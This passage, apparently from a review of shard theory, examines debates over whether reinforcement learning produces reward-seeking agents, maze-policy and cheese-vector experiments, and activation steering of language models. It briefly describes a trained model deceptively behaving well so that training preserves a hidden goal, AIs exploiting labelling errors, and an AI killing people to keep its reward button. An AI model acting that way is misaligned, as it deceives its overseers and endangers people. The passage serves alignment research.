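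For example, suppose the trainers reward 1,000 approaches, 20 of them to fakes. The look-alike shard predicts all 1,000 rewards and the diamond shard predicts 980. If each shard's weight grew in proportion to the number of rewards it predicted, the two weights would end up almost equal. But if training worked like Bayesian updating and each fake favoured the look-alike shard by 19 to 1, the 20 fakes together would favour it by 19<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, to 1.

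A policy gradient follows neither rule exactly. If only one shard acts at a time, the two-strategy equation from the discussion of Christiano's objection applies, with a reward gap of 0.02. If the two shards start with equal control, the look-alike shard controls 90% of decisions after about 330 updates at a learning rate of 1. But if the shards' bids add together, every rewarded approach to a real diamond strengthens both, and the diamond shard doesn't have to shrink. The robot would still approach fakes, but it would also value diamonds. Shard theory doesn't predict which case is right. Researchers could find out by training networks on data with different proportions of fakes, then making them choose between a real diamond and a fake that they can tell apart.

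Turner also argued that an agent doesn't want to fool itself. He imagined a diamond shard with a flaw that makes it respond strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on one particular Tuesday. An AI that knew about the flaw wouldn't grow the bacteria, because it would predict that doing so produces no diamonds. This reply only covers flaws that the AI recognizes. It doesn't help in Wentworth's case, because an AI that had learned to value look-alikes would see nothing wrong with a fake.

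Another participant suggested that if the AI came to endorse its concern for diamonds before it understood the labelling errors, it might avoid fakes to protect that concern. Wentworth called this a valid argument but expected the AI to learn to exploit errors long before it could control its own training. Turner said the exchange had left him a little more worried about such errors.

Wentworth also noticed that nothing in the plan rewards the AI for creating diamonds. The AI might want only to be near them, or even dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that trainers could add rewards for making diamonds, although he expected the AI to want more diamonds even without them. Wentworth said these faults are much easier to spot if one assumes that the agent will optimize whatever generates its reward. Turner was willing to ask whether training directly rewards the desired behaviour,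 but he still rejected Wentworth's assumption as a guide.

### Which rewards produce which values?

These disputes were hard to settle because nobody could predict which shards a given series of rewards would produce. Thomas Kwa raised this as a general objection in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*. The post opens with Soares's demand to know what would have to be true of the world for such a plan to have a chance of working. Kwa and Udell wrote down one version of the plan and spent an hour looking for ways it could fail. Kwa concluded that researchers don't understand how rewards lead to shards, that it is hard to predict how values will develop, and that these problems might be no easier than inner and outer alignment.

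Turner strongly disagreed with the comparison. He thought inner and outer alignment go against the way minds naturally form and turn one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Even if he was right, his reply gave no method for predicting shards.

Turner gave a different reply in January 2023 to a critic who thought the theory left too many choices open. He said that ordinary training might produce agents with many values, including some concern for people, even if nobody could yet show that it would. The critic answered that developers have to make many choices, and that without better concepts they are likely to get some of them wrong. Turner's point is logically sound, but it gives developers no reason for confidence. Kwa's objection would be much weaker if researchers could correctly predict, before training and across many runs, which tendencies a reward schedule would produce and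 where each would be active.

Lawrence Chan gave some reasons to expect such forecasts to fail. He did not know how to identify a shard, even in himself, and urged the group to find a working definition. He also expected it to be very difficult to find a reward schedule that produces the values designers want.

Chan's evidence came from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks solve it by representing numbers as waves of several frequencies. One network had settled on five main frequencies. Of four more that differed only in their random starting points, three had four main frequencies and one had three. Architecture mattered even more, as a one-layer transformer used three to five frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of about the same size used up to 50.

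This shows that small accidents can change how a network solves a problem. It is weaker evidence about values, because networks with different frequencies can still give the same sums. In the diamond plan, Turner had cited evidence pointing the other way: researchers found that networks of different architectures learn to classify images in a similar order. But they could make this pattern disappear by using artificial data. Modular addition is also an artificial task, so the two results may be compatible.

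A commenter on the diamond plan raised a related doubt. The plan depends on values that form early and shape what the AI learns later, but each update changes the parameters less in a larger network, so early experiences may have less lasting influence. The commenter thought it "too good to be true" that the quirks of gradient descent should be just what alignment needs. Turner replied that seeming too good to be true didn't make it false. Researchers could test whether early experiences matter less in larger networks by giving networks of several sizes the same rewards in different orders and comparing their later preferences.

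### Heritable values and learning from the top down

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that shard theory's account of human values makes the newborn mind too close to a blank slate. He relied on behaviour genetics research on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences explain. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. He put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed religious, moral and economic attitudes that are also heritable.

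Turner had already answered a similar objection. He said that mathematical ability is heritable, but that genes probably don't contain any mathematics. They might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how neurons are first connected. In shard theory, genes can also act through reward. If inherited differences in the response to sugar explained half of the variation in how much adults like juice, the heritability of liking juice would be 0.5, even if no genes referred to juice.

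Miller acknowledged that behaviour genetics explains differences between people without showing how a trait develops. His figures therefore don't refute shard theory, but they show that it is incomplete. A bigger problem for the theory, which he emphasized less, is that growing up in the same household typically has little effect on how similar people become. If past rewards form values, one might expect children whose parents reward the same things to have similar values. Supporters could reply that siblings have different experiences and respond differently to the same ones, but this makes the theory harder to test. Researchers could make progress by finding genetic variants associated with a particular value and checking whether those variants affect what people find rewarding.

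Miller also doubted that the theory explains why people avoid wireheading, since billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television and games. One reader replied that almost nobody asks a surgeon to wire up their brain's reward centres, even though many people know how pleasant it might be. Miller also asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others do not. The theory can explain the difference by pointing to different shards or reward circuits, but it does not predict who is at risk.

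In June 2024 *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, a review of the psychology of learning, responded to Chan's request for an expert opinion. It said the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them. But it objected that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. For example, someone who becomes vegetarian after reading a book may stop wanting meat at home, in restaurants and at friends' houses, without a separate penalty in each place.

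Pope and Turner have part of an answer, because shards respond to what the world model predicts, and a book can change those predictions. That explains how someone who already cares about animals might stop eating them, but not how an argument could create a concern that no reward had strengthened. A useful experiment would change what people believe about an outcome without changing their rewards, then measure how far the new preference spreads to unfamiliar situations.

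### Do shards turn into a maximizer?

By 2024 some critics had come to think shard theory wasn't enough of a theory to refute. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a summary from January 2023, had called it a theory of human values and a way of thinking about alignment. The summary said it made too few concrete predictions to be a theory of how trained agents form values yet. In March 2024 Richard Ngo went further and called it "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated machine learning researchers' common assumption that networks are collections of heuristics.

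Ngo also thought that shard theory's advocates were so determined to reject the model of an agent as a maximizer that they neglected what he considered the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. He was interested in how simple heuristics combine into subagents, which combine into larger and more goal-directed ones. For instance, a person's many separate impulses to care about others might grow into a utilitarian outlook that governs most of their choices.

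Turner replied that he had once written about this question in some detail but had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory. He also distinguished shards from a collection of shallow heuristics, saying that shards interlock and gradually build up intelligence. This clarifies what he meant but doesn't add a prediction. Turner had conceded much of Ngo's complaint in 2022. A commenter on the diamond plan said then that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little explanation of what happens in between. Turner agreed that there was a "substantial gap" and said he was trying to write out how planning with shards would work.

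The end of the diamond plan makes the gap more serious. Once the AI's shards have merged into one stable utility function, it is hard to say how the AI differs from the maximizer that shard theory was meant to replace. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making…*, Soares predicted that the first artificial minds would be a "spaghetti-code mess" that sorts itself out in unpredictable ways. Both sides therefore expected AI to start out messy and become more coherent. Chan did not know whether some shards would take control along the way or all of them would merge.

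What still separates the two sides is how much of the early mixture they expect to survive. Turner expected the shards to trade with each other, so that several values would share the future. Whether they would depends on the form those values take. Suppose an AI divides *R* units of resources between diamonds and human approval, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each value has diminishing returns, the AI might maximize

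$$0.6\ln x_D + 0.4\ln x_A \quad\text{where}\quad x_D + x_A = R$$

It then spends 60% of its resources on diamonds and 40% on approval. But if every extra diamond counts equally, the first term becomes 0.6*x*<sub>*D*</sub>. The AI then spends only 0.4/0.6 (about 0.67) units on approval, however large *R* is, and puts everything else into diamonds.

The gambles in Turner's plan push the AI towards this second result. An agent with logarithmic values would take the two certain diamonds, so rewarding the gamble trains it to value each extra diamond more equally. A plan about human values carries the opposite risk, that some stray value might be the one without diminishing returns. A commenter asked Turner what would stop an AI from spending vast resources on values that are not human, and he called this a great point. A handshake that guaranteed every shard a share would prevent this. LessWrong's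 topic page on *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in a large network could be intelligent enough to negotiate, but the theory doesn't specify the terms they would agree on.

Turner also expected such an agent to use its values differently from a maximizer that searches all possible plans for the one it rates highest. That kind of search tends to find plans that exploit errors in the ratings. Turner argued that shards also influence which plans an agent thinks about. Someone who wants to spend time with friends does not look for the plan most likely to make them falsely believe that they are. The commenter who had pointed out the gap asked how this differs from thinking very hard about what to do, since a long enough search would also turn up plans that only look good. Turner was confident that there is a difference but had no general rule for which plans an agent would decline to consider.

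To find out whether shard theory adds anything to the maximizer model, researchers would have to track networks with different early values as they became more capable. Shard theory would be useful if those early values predicted what each network pursued once it could plan far ahead, even if every network ended up with a utility function. The maximizer model would be enough if the networks all converged on power or reward regardless of their early values.

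## What did experiments inspired by shard theory find?

Turner's group, known as Team Shard, began its experiments in 2022 within MATS, a mentoring program for alignment researchers. It planned to put agents trained on known rewards in new situations and offer them various things that had accompanied reward in training. The group expected an agent to pursue many of these things, and thought that an agent that pursued only the rewarded object would come close to refuting shard theory.

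OpenAI had trained an agent to make diamond pickaxes in Minecraft. Given a full stack of diamonds at the start, the agent punched trees and made basic tools instead of making pickaxes straight away. This early observation seemed to fit shard theory, but almost any account of the agent's motives would predict it, because OpenAI had also given the agent smaller rewards for those earlier steps. The shard theory group later settled on a simpler game in which only one thing brought reward.

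### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin-collecting agent, had also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese brought a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Team Shard focused on a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. The network had 3.5 million parameters, took an image of the whole maze as input and had no memory of earlier moves. The group described its results in a March 2023 forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a fuller analysis in a paper with the same title.

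When the cheese was outside the top-right region, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ran towards the top right. To find out what made the difference, Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The three features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing that the mouse would reach it would have been correct in 71.4%, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

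The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour to cheese near the corner, but in another it skipped a two-square detour to cheese further from the corner. Turner attributed this to a cheese shard that is more active in places like those where the mouse had been rewarded.

He had also used shard theory to predict that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the number of steps. For an agent that maximized discounted reward, only the number of steps would matter. The first regressions supported this prediction, but some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs showed no such effect. The effect could also come from the network's design, since its convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image. Support for shard theory's most distinctive prediction about the mouse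 is rather weak.

### Moving the target

The group then looked inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels in which the high values moved when the cheese moved.

To check that these channels mainly carry the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the mouse's most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When its cheese was elsewhere, the move changed in 40%. The March post had used a cruder measure, the average change in the probabilities of all moves throughout the maze, and found changes of 0.88% and 1.26%, a smaller difference than Turner would have expected. The later measure is more informative because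 most squares offer no choice between cheese and corner. However, the 11% of moves that changed even with the cheese in the same place suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

The researchers could also often draw the mouse past the real cheese to a chosen part of the maze by setting a single corresponding activation in channel 55 to 5.5. Mini and colleagues then removed the cheese and calculated the mouse's average probability, per step, of moving directly towards each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, a mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, although it might still reach the target less directly. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

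In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations on every move, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding the vector had almost no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse when they added it, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The two successful edits also worked when applied together.

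A cheese vector from one maze generally worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the network and may leave the mouse's interest in cheese unchanged. A commenter raised a similar doubt about channel 55, asking why the group called it part of the mouse's motivation rather than part of its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivations must ultimately consist of simple computations, and that anything that draws the mouse to the cheese's apparent location is part of its cheese-seeking. The group also thought different channels encouraged cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

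Turner's usage is reasonable, but it makes the edits less informative about values. A thirsty person who is wrongly told that the juice is in another room will go there, without any change in how much they want juice. A better test would change how far the mouse will go for cheese while preserving its information about where the cheese is. Researchers could check that this information is preserved by trying to read the cheese's location from later layers.

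### How the forecasts fared

Before publishing the results, the group asked LessWrong readers to estimate the probabilities that the network had a single goal, several context-dependent goals or something stranger. According to the March post, recent forecasters had expected it not to have a single goal. The finding was therefore not very surprising, which limits how much it supports shard theory over other views.

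Another question was how few activations the group would need to edit to send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. The lowest option was 0.01%. Editing a single activation, 0.003% of that layer, did not work reliably everywhere. For the largest mazes, Turner roughly estimated that editing 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. He said the group had not answered every question and had included some only to avoid giving away its findings.

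Early in the project, Turner gave a 60% chance that adding or subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, because several other vectors had failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% five days later after further results and reading. He recorded no forecast before he first moved the high activations in channel 55. The group made some correct predictions, but the post contains no scored comparison between shard theory's forecasts and a rival theory's.

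### Several goals or shallow heuristics?

Turner argued that the mouse's behavior refutes very confident versions of the claim that training selects goals which maximize reward. The network learned to go to the top-right region even though this was not enough to earn the reward, since the cheese could be anywhere in that region. One commenter doubted that anyone held the view Turner was attacking.

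A mouse that headed for the top right until it was near the cheese, then went to the cheese, would also earn full reward in training and still misbehave in new mazes. Selection for reward could favour this simple policy as much as one that always seeks cheese. The results count against the idea that the network learned a single simple target, but they do not distinguish two competing shards from one rule with two parts.

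Still, the mouse does more than repeat fixed movements. It finds its way through mazes it has never seen, and after an edit it can often navigate to a new target. The network therefore has a general ability to navigate, which it can apply to several targets. But the study found no evidence that the network compares plans or predicts their consequences. These targets can reasonably be called context-dependent goals if a goal is just a place the mouse tends to navigate towards. The evidence that the mouse has values in a richer sense is much weaker.

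A commenter on Team Shard's earlier plans had doubted that such simple models could test the theory. The commenter thought that if shard theory was wrong, more capable models would reveal this by abandoning the goals they had learned early on. Another critic proposed training the mouse with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and offered even odds that it would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that result, but did not think it would matter much for applying shard theory to language models. The experiment would at least show whether the mouse's divided behaviour persists under a different training method.

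### Are the shards separate?

Shard theory left open whether different values have separate circuits. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) called the alternative "one big circuit" and noted that studying a network's internals could answer the question. The cheese-tracking channels give some support to separate circuits, but a channel that locates an object is not the same as a circuit that pursues it.

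In July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels directed the agent up, right, down or left. When the cheese was in the top-right region, these channels directed the agent to the cheese, but when it was elsewhere, they often directed the agent to the top right. Since the same channels served both targets, any separate shards for the cheese and the top-right corner are more likely to be earlier in the network.

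A study from September 2024, *Exploring shard like behavior*, found that the cheese's proximity had the most influence in a network's later layers, especially the one just before the value head. The value head estimates future reward, so the layer feeding it should reflect the distance to the cheese whether or not the network has shards. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against shard theory.

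*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* gives more direct evidence against the idea that each goal has a separate component. It built on the maze study and found that goals shared channels, with none specializing in a particular goal. Activations were strongly negative at regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects. Adding the same number to every activation in a channel could completely redirect the agent. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into simpler features, showed the same sharing. So an agent can pursue different targets at different times without a separate channel for each one.

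Other networks do learn to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, published in 2026, studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using weights that encode how each move changes a box's position. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so a different path can form. Shards are supposed to influence a planner like this one, but Sokoban leaves little room for them to conflict because every box has to reach a target.

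### From cheese vectors to language models

The cheese vector had a larger influence on research beyond the maze experiments. In May 2023 Turner's group reported using the same kind of arithmetic on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues later tested the method on more models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023).

As a language model processes a prompt, it stores a list of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then run it on a user's prompt and change the activations at that layer to

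$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Here *h* comes from the user's prompt, *h*<sub>+</sub> from "Love" and *h*<sub>−</sub> from "Hate", while *c* sets the strength of the effect. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations per token at each layer, but this example uses only two. If "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (−1, 1), the steering vector is (4, 0). With *c* set to 5, adding (20, 0) to the activations from the user's prompt changes (2, 7) to (22, 7). The remaining layers then run as usual. In the group's best-known example, the model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the continuation was a compliment to the reader.

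Adding a vector for weddings at the most effective layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The group also compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" before a text, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector reduced perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by 0.6% on unrelated sentences. The added word reduced it by 11% on wedding sentences but raised it by 13.2% on unrelated ones, so the vector's effect was more specific to weddings.

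The effects on toxic language were smaller. In the OPT model, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of poor fluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In LLaMA-3, a newer model that was less toxic to begin with, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency. The group had also selected its May 2023 demonstrations as the best of three. After about an hour of trying, it had failed to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write in French, and it could not use a vector to teach the model a rule about what to write after a particular word.

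Shard theory gave the group a reason to expect steering to work. If different situations activate different goals, a network's activations should contain information about which goal is active, and changing those activations might change the goal. But GPT-2-XL learned only to predict text, without reinforcement learning, so it had no history of reward from which shards could form. Steering it shows that researchers can add together the model's representations of topics and sentiments, but this is weak evidence about how reward produces values.

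The general technique was not new either. Researchers had added a "smile vector" to image models, and in 2022 another group had steered a language model with vectors found by optimization. Turner and colleagues contributed a much quicker method that needs only two prompts and no optimization. In December 2023, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* replaced the pair of prompts with two sets of text. It subtracted the average activations for a sample of the model's training data from the average for text with the desired property.

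After Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a model steered to mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, Turner said that he had foreseen the importance of such methods and that researchers gave his group's work too little credit. Steering was still an active research area in 2026, when *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* appeared.

Turner and colleagues had suggested that steering might bring out combinations of abilities that no prompt could. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) started with a vector that made a model answer in German, then searched for text that would have the same internal effect when added to the end of a prompt. The resulting text reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models, so a prompt can do nearly everything the vector does, at least for choosing a language.

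### What the experiments tested

Of Chan's nine theses, the maze study most clearly supports the claim that a reward function can be a poor guide to what an agent wants. The network received reward only for reaching cheese, but it often ignored cheese in new mazes. Langosco and colleagues had already discovered this behaviour. Team Shard then showed when it happened and found some of the activations involved. Whether the study also supports the claim that agents consist of shards depends on how "shard" is defined. Team Shard found tendencies that are stronger in some situations than others, but did not isolate a complete circuit for any of them.

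The study has some bearing on whether rewards shape values reliably. Most of the effects of distance appeared in more than a dozen of the networks, even though they had been trained with cheese in regions of different sizes. But the researchers analysed existing networks rather than choosing values in advance and then finding rewards that produced them.

Shard theory's more ambitious claims remain untested. None of these experiments showed shards influencing which plans a planner chooses or valuing things represented in a world model. The maze study examined networks only after training, so it could not show whether strategic shards displace others during training or whether early rewards have lasting effects. Testing the theory's account of human values would require evidence from people.

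Researchers would need a way to identify shards before they could test most of these claims. One LessWrong user suggested recording how reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters, using a sparse autoencoder to find recurring patterns in those changes, and calling each pattern a shard. This would connect each shard to the rewards that formed it, as Pope and Turner's definition requires, and let researchers check whether repeating the training produces the same shards.

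## Had anyone made the mistake, and were the ideas new?

Critics also doubted that the ideas were new. Some said that no serious researcher believed what "Reward is not the optimization target" denies, and that others had already published the correct view. Shard theory drew a similar complaint. The dispute also bears on earlier work on AI risk. Turner had declared any reasoning based on reward optimization "suspect until otherwise supported", so the more common the mistake was, the more of that work needs revising.

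### Who believed that agents pursue reward?

Richard Ngo commented on the essay that he had changed his mind in a similar way some time before. He thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly, and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, even in mainstream reinforcement learning. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), agreed that many alignment researchers used to get this wrong, but he thought it "extremely clear" that most serious ones understood the distinction by 2022.

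Turner had considered this and found it unlikely, because the same researchers kept making statements that seemed to imply the opposite. Another participant suggested that people did understand the point but had not applied it to the rest of their reasoning. The best evidence is what people wrote, and Turner's examples vary a lot in strength.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a widely read LessWrong post of June 2022, is a weak example of the mistake. In 2025 Turner recalled it as a case of a prominent thinker seeming to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition. The relevant passage argues that current methods, if they work at all, can aim an AI only at its sensory data or its reward. It adds that if a powerful enough AI did optimize either, it would kill everyone, for instance to keep control of its reward button. Earlier in the list,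 Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point as Turner, that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that goes on pursuing that function in new situations. He also uses the same comparison with people and genetic fitness. So the post doesn't assert that trained AIs seek reward by definition. At most, Yudkowsky applied his own point inconsistently by treating reward as something training can aim an AI at.

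Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook is a better example. Explaining their definition, they write that an agent need not achieve the maximum but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This attributes reward-seeking to every reinforcement learning agent by definition. However, their "agent" is a learner that keeps changing with experience, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the passage to illustrate learning as endless adaptation. Turner, by contrast, was writing about the policy that training produces.

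*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes a success metric, which determines how a learner's dispositions change, from a target state, which the learner acts to bring about. If training stops before deployment, the deployed system only chooses actions, whereas the dispositions of a continual learner, such as a person, keep changing as it acts. Sutton and Barto's sentence is reasonable if reward is the success metric, but it is not evidence that reward is also the target state. Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent, which may be why people so easily move from one meaning of "goal" to the other.

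Turner's appendix also quotes a neuroscience review's statement that animals learn to choose actions "to obtain rewards and avoid punishments". This is an empirical claim about animals, and the rewards in experiments on them are things like food, which an animal can want without wanting a training signal.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Turner criticized in a later post, comes closest to the mistake Turner described. Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning methods typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He infers that such a system will tend to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent, and so considers the whole approach unpromising. One commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that he meant the older kind of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on its own in an environment, and not the modern kind, in which people rate a model's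 answers. But REINFORCE also belongs to the older kind, and its update rule doesn't require a policy that seeks reward.

The paper by Michael Cohen and co-authors on agents that intervene in their reward derives its conclusion from stated assumptions about an idealized agent. Turner described it as a very strong version of the view that policies will maximize reward "because that's the point of RL", but the paper doesn't treat its conclusion as true by definition.

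Turner also objected to a talk at an alignment workshop by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and deep learning pioneer. According to Turner's retrospective on the essay, Bengio claimed very confidently that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers. Turner challenged one of the slides during questions, and Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent Bengio the essay, but it did not persuade him.

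A LessWrong user suggested that Bengio and Turner had misunderstood each other, because Bengio was describing what training searches for and Turner was describing the goals the trained policy ends up with. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about how trained policies behave outside their training data, and that the next slide cited Cohen's paper. He added that Bengio later seemed to back down, though in a way that did not fit the slides. If Turner's account is right, Bengio was making a prediction about trained systems. Turner said in 2025 that Bengio thought the claim was true by definition, but that is less clear.

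Some people did hold the view in that form. One commenter under the essay wrote that reward must "by definition" be what reinforcement learning agents optimize for, and another wrote that having a reward system means maximizing reward. A reviewer who had read *Risks from Learned Optimization* and could repeat its terms said the idea made sense to them only after reading Turner. Turner himself had held the mistaken view through a doctorate on the subject. However, Turner's examples don't show that the mistake was common among alignment researchers by 2022.

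### What the essay added to earlier work

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* commented that the essay's basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in that paper. The paper does distinguish a training process that optimizes from a trained system that optimizes. Its example is a bottle cap, which people have optimized to keep water in a bottle but which does not itself search for ways to do so. By the same reasoning, a policy can earn a lot of reward without trying to.

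Turner answered that this was only half of his essay. The other half was that a reward function is a different type of thing from a utility function, whereas the 2019 paper calls the reward function the "base objective". For example, suppose the litter robot's engineer multiplies every reward by 10. If the rewards were utilities, this would change nothing, because the ranking of outcomes and gambles would stay the same. But the robot's updates become ten times as large, provided the baseline is scaled to match. In the earlier example, binning one can raised the probability of binning from 0.20 to about 0.32. With the larger rewards, it raises the probability to about 0.99, and the robot will rarely try anything else.

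The co-author considered the word "objective" a matter of terminology. He said everyone involved had understood training as reinforcing computations that already exist, and that the paper's account of deception makes no sense otherwise. In that account, a model that understands its training behaves well so that training will preserve its own, different goal. He admitted the paper may not have communicated this well. His description of training matches the claim Turner corrected in November 2022, so the earlier work shared the essay's flaw on this point.

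*Utility ≠ Reward*, a 2019 essay based on a talk about the same research, comes even closer. It distinguishes systems that are "optimised" from systems that are "optimising", and uses this to explain why a trained system's goal may differ from its reward. Turner cited it in a footnote and said he went further by denying that reward encodes a goal at all and by predicting that trained agents probably would not strongly optimize any reward signal, original or otherwise.

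But the first of these steps was not new either. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) has a section headed "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents", which describes rewards as signals that guide training, not as sources of value for the agent. It uses reward shaping as an example, as Turner later did, because the rewards that steer an agent towards a goal are distinct from the value of achieving it. When a reader pointed this out, Turner said he should probably read the report, since it "made these points well before I did".

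Ngo had published a similar view in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), arguing that an objective function is a powerful tool because samples from it shape an agent's motivations and thinking, not because it defines them. Steven Byrnes had also noted, in a post on model-based learning and wireheading, that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if agents plan to maximize future reward. Turner quoted this remark but thought many of those experts were expressing a false belief.

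Earlier writers had mostly argued that a trained agent need not pursue reward. Turner argued that it probably wouldn't, and offered a mechanism to explain why. He also gave practical advice based on this argument, such as to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. His argument is the most original part of the essay and also the most disputed, since Christiano's selection objection applies to it but not to the older, weaker claim. The essay also explained the older claim in a way that more people understood.

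### Earlier accounts of shards

Jan Kulveit reached a harsher version of the same verdict when he assessed *The shard theory of human values* for LessWrong's 2022 review. Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had some stake in the question because he had written about the structure of human values several years earlier. He thought that most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. He called the new claims "usually somewhat confused".

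Kulveit traced the true claims to models of the mind as many agents and to research on predictive processing and active inference, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its inputs, then corrects its model or acts to make the predictions come true. On AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he described active inference as a very ambitious field, started in neuroscience by people such as Karl Friston, whose proponents claim it offers a general theory of agency in living systems. CHAI's notice of October 2022 listed predictive processing and reinforcement learning among shard theory's starting points.

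The two approaches differ over where motivation comes from. One critic of an earlier post about predictive minds complained that the picture was too flexible and left out goals. Kulveit agreed that an active inference agent needs something like a bias towards optimism before it will pursue anything. He suggested that evolution supplies this bias through signals about the body's state, such as temperature and blood sugar. Pope and Turner relied on reward instead.

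Kaj Sotala's posts on subagents are a closer match. Chan, writing as LawrenceC, had listed several differences between shard theory and models of the mind as a group of agents. He said shards can be inactive most of the time, and that they bid for plans using learned strategies instead of planning for themselves. Sotala replied that his model already had these features. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, subagents send competing bids to a mechanism that selects a winner, based partly on past reinforcement and on which subagents have predicted well. Some subagents pursue goals, while "habitual" ones mostly carry out strategies that reinforcement has strengthened.

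Another of Sotala's posts explains how such a system could appear to plan when it doesn't. If getting angry has often led to harm, reward can strengthen a rule that produces a feeling of confusion, which blocks the anger. It then looks as if some part of the person wants to be confused. Chan agreed that the similarities were substantial and apologized for not having reviewed the posts.

Other readers had seen similar bidding described elsewhere. One quoted a description of how a lamprey, a primitive fish, decides what to do. Regions of its brain bid for behaviours such as fleeing or tracking prey, the strength of each bid depends on the situation, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. This reader took the resemblance as evidence that shard theory was right. It may be, if Pope and Turner arrived at the idea independently, but it also counts against the idea's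 novelty. Another reader mentioned a 1999 paper by Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh on "options", which are small policies that a higher-level controller can switch on or off and that reinforcement can improve.

Kulveit's main example of a confused new claim was the idea that the genome cannot access learned concepts. He pointed out that evolution had built elaborate systems for controlling the body long before the cortex existed, and that it could connect the cortex to these systems through signals from inside the body. When someone recognizes a lion, for example, older circuits release chemicals that change the state of the body. The person feels this change, and it becomes part of how the learned model represents lions. Genes can then influence the concept without encoding where the brain stores it.

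This is a good objection to the claim in its general form, and it resembles the account of salt-deprived rats that Pope later accepted. It works best for concepts with a reliable bodily response, such as danger or food. Kulveit describes the idea only briefly and doesn't explain how the same circuits would identify something as abstract as another person's reputation.

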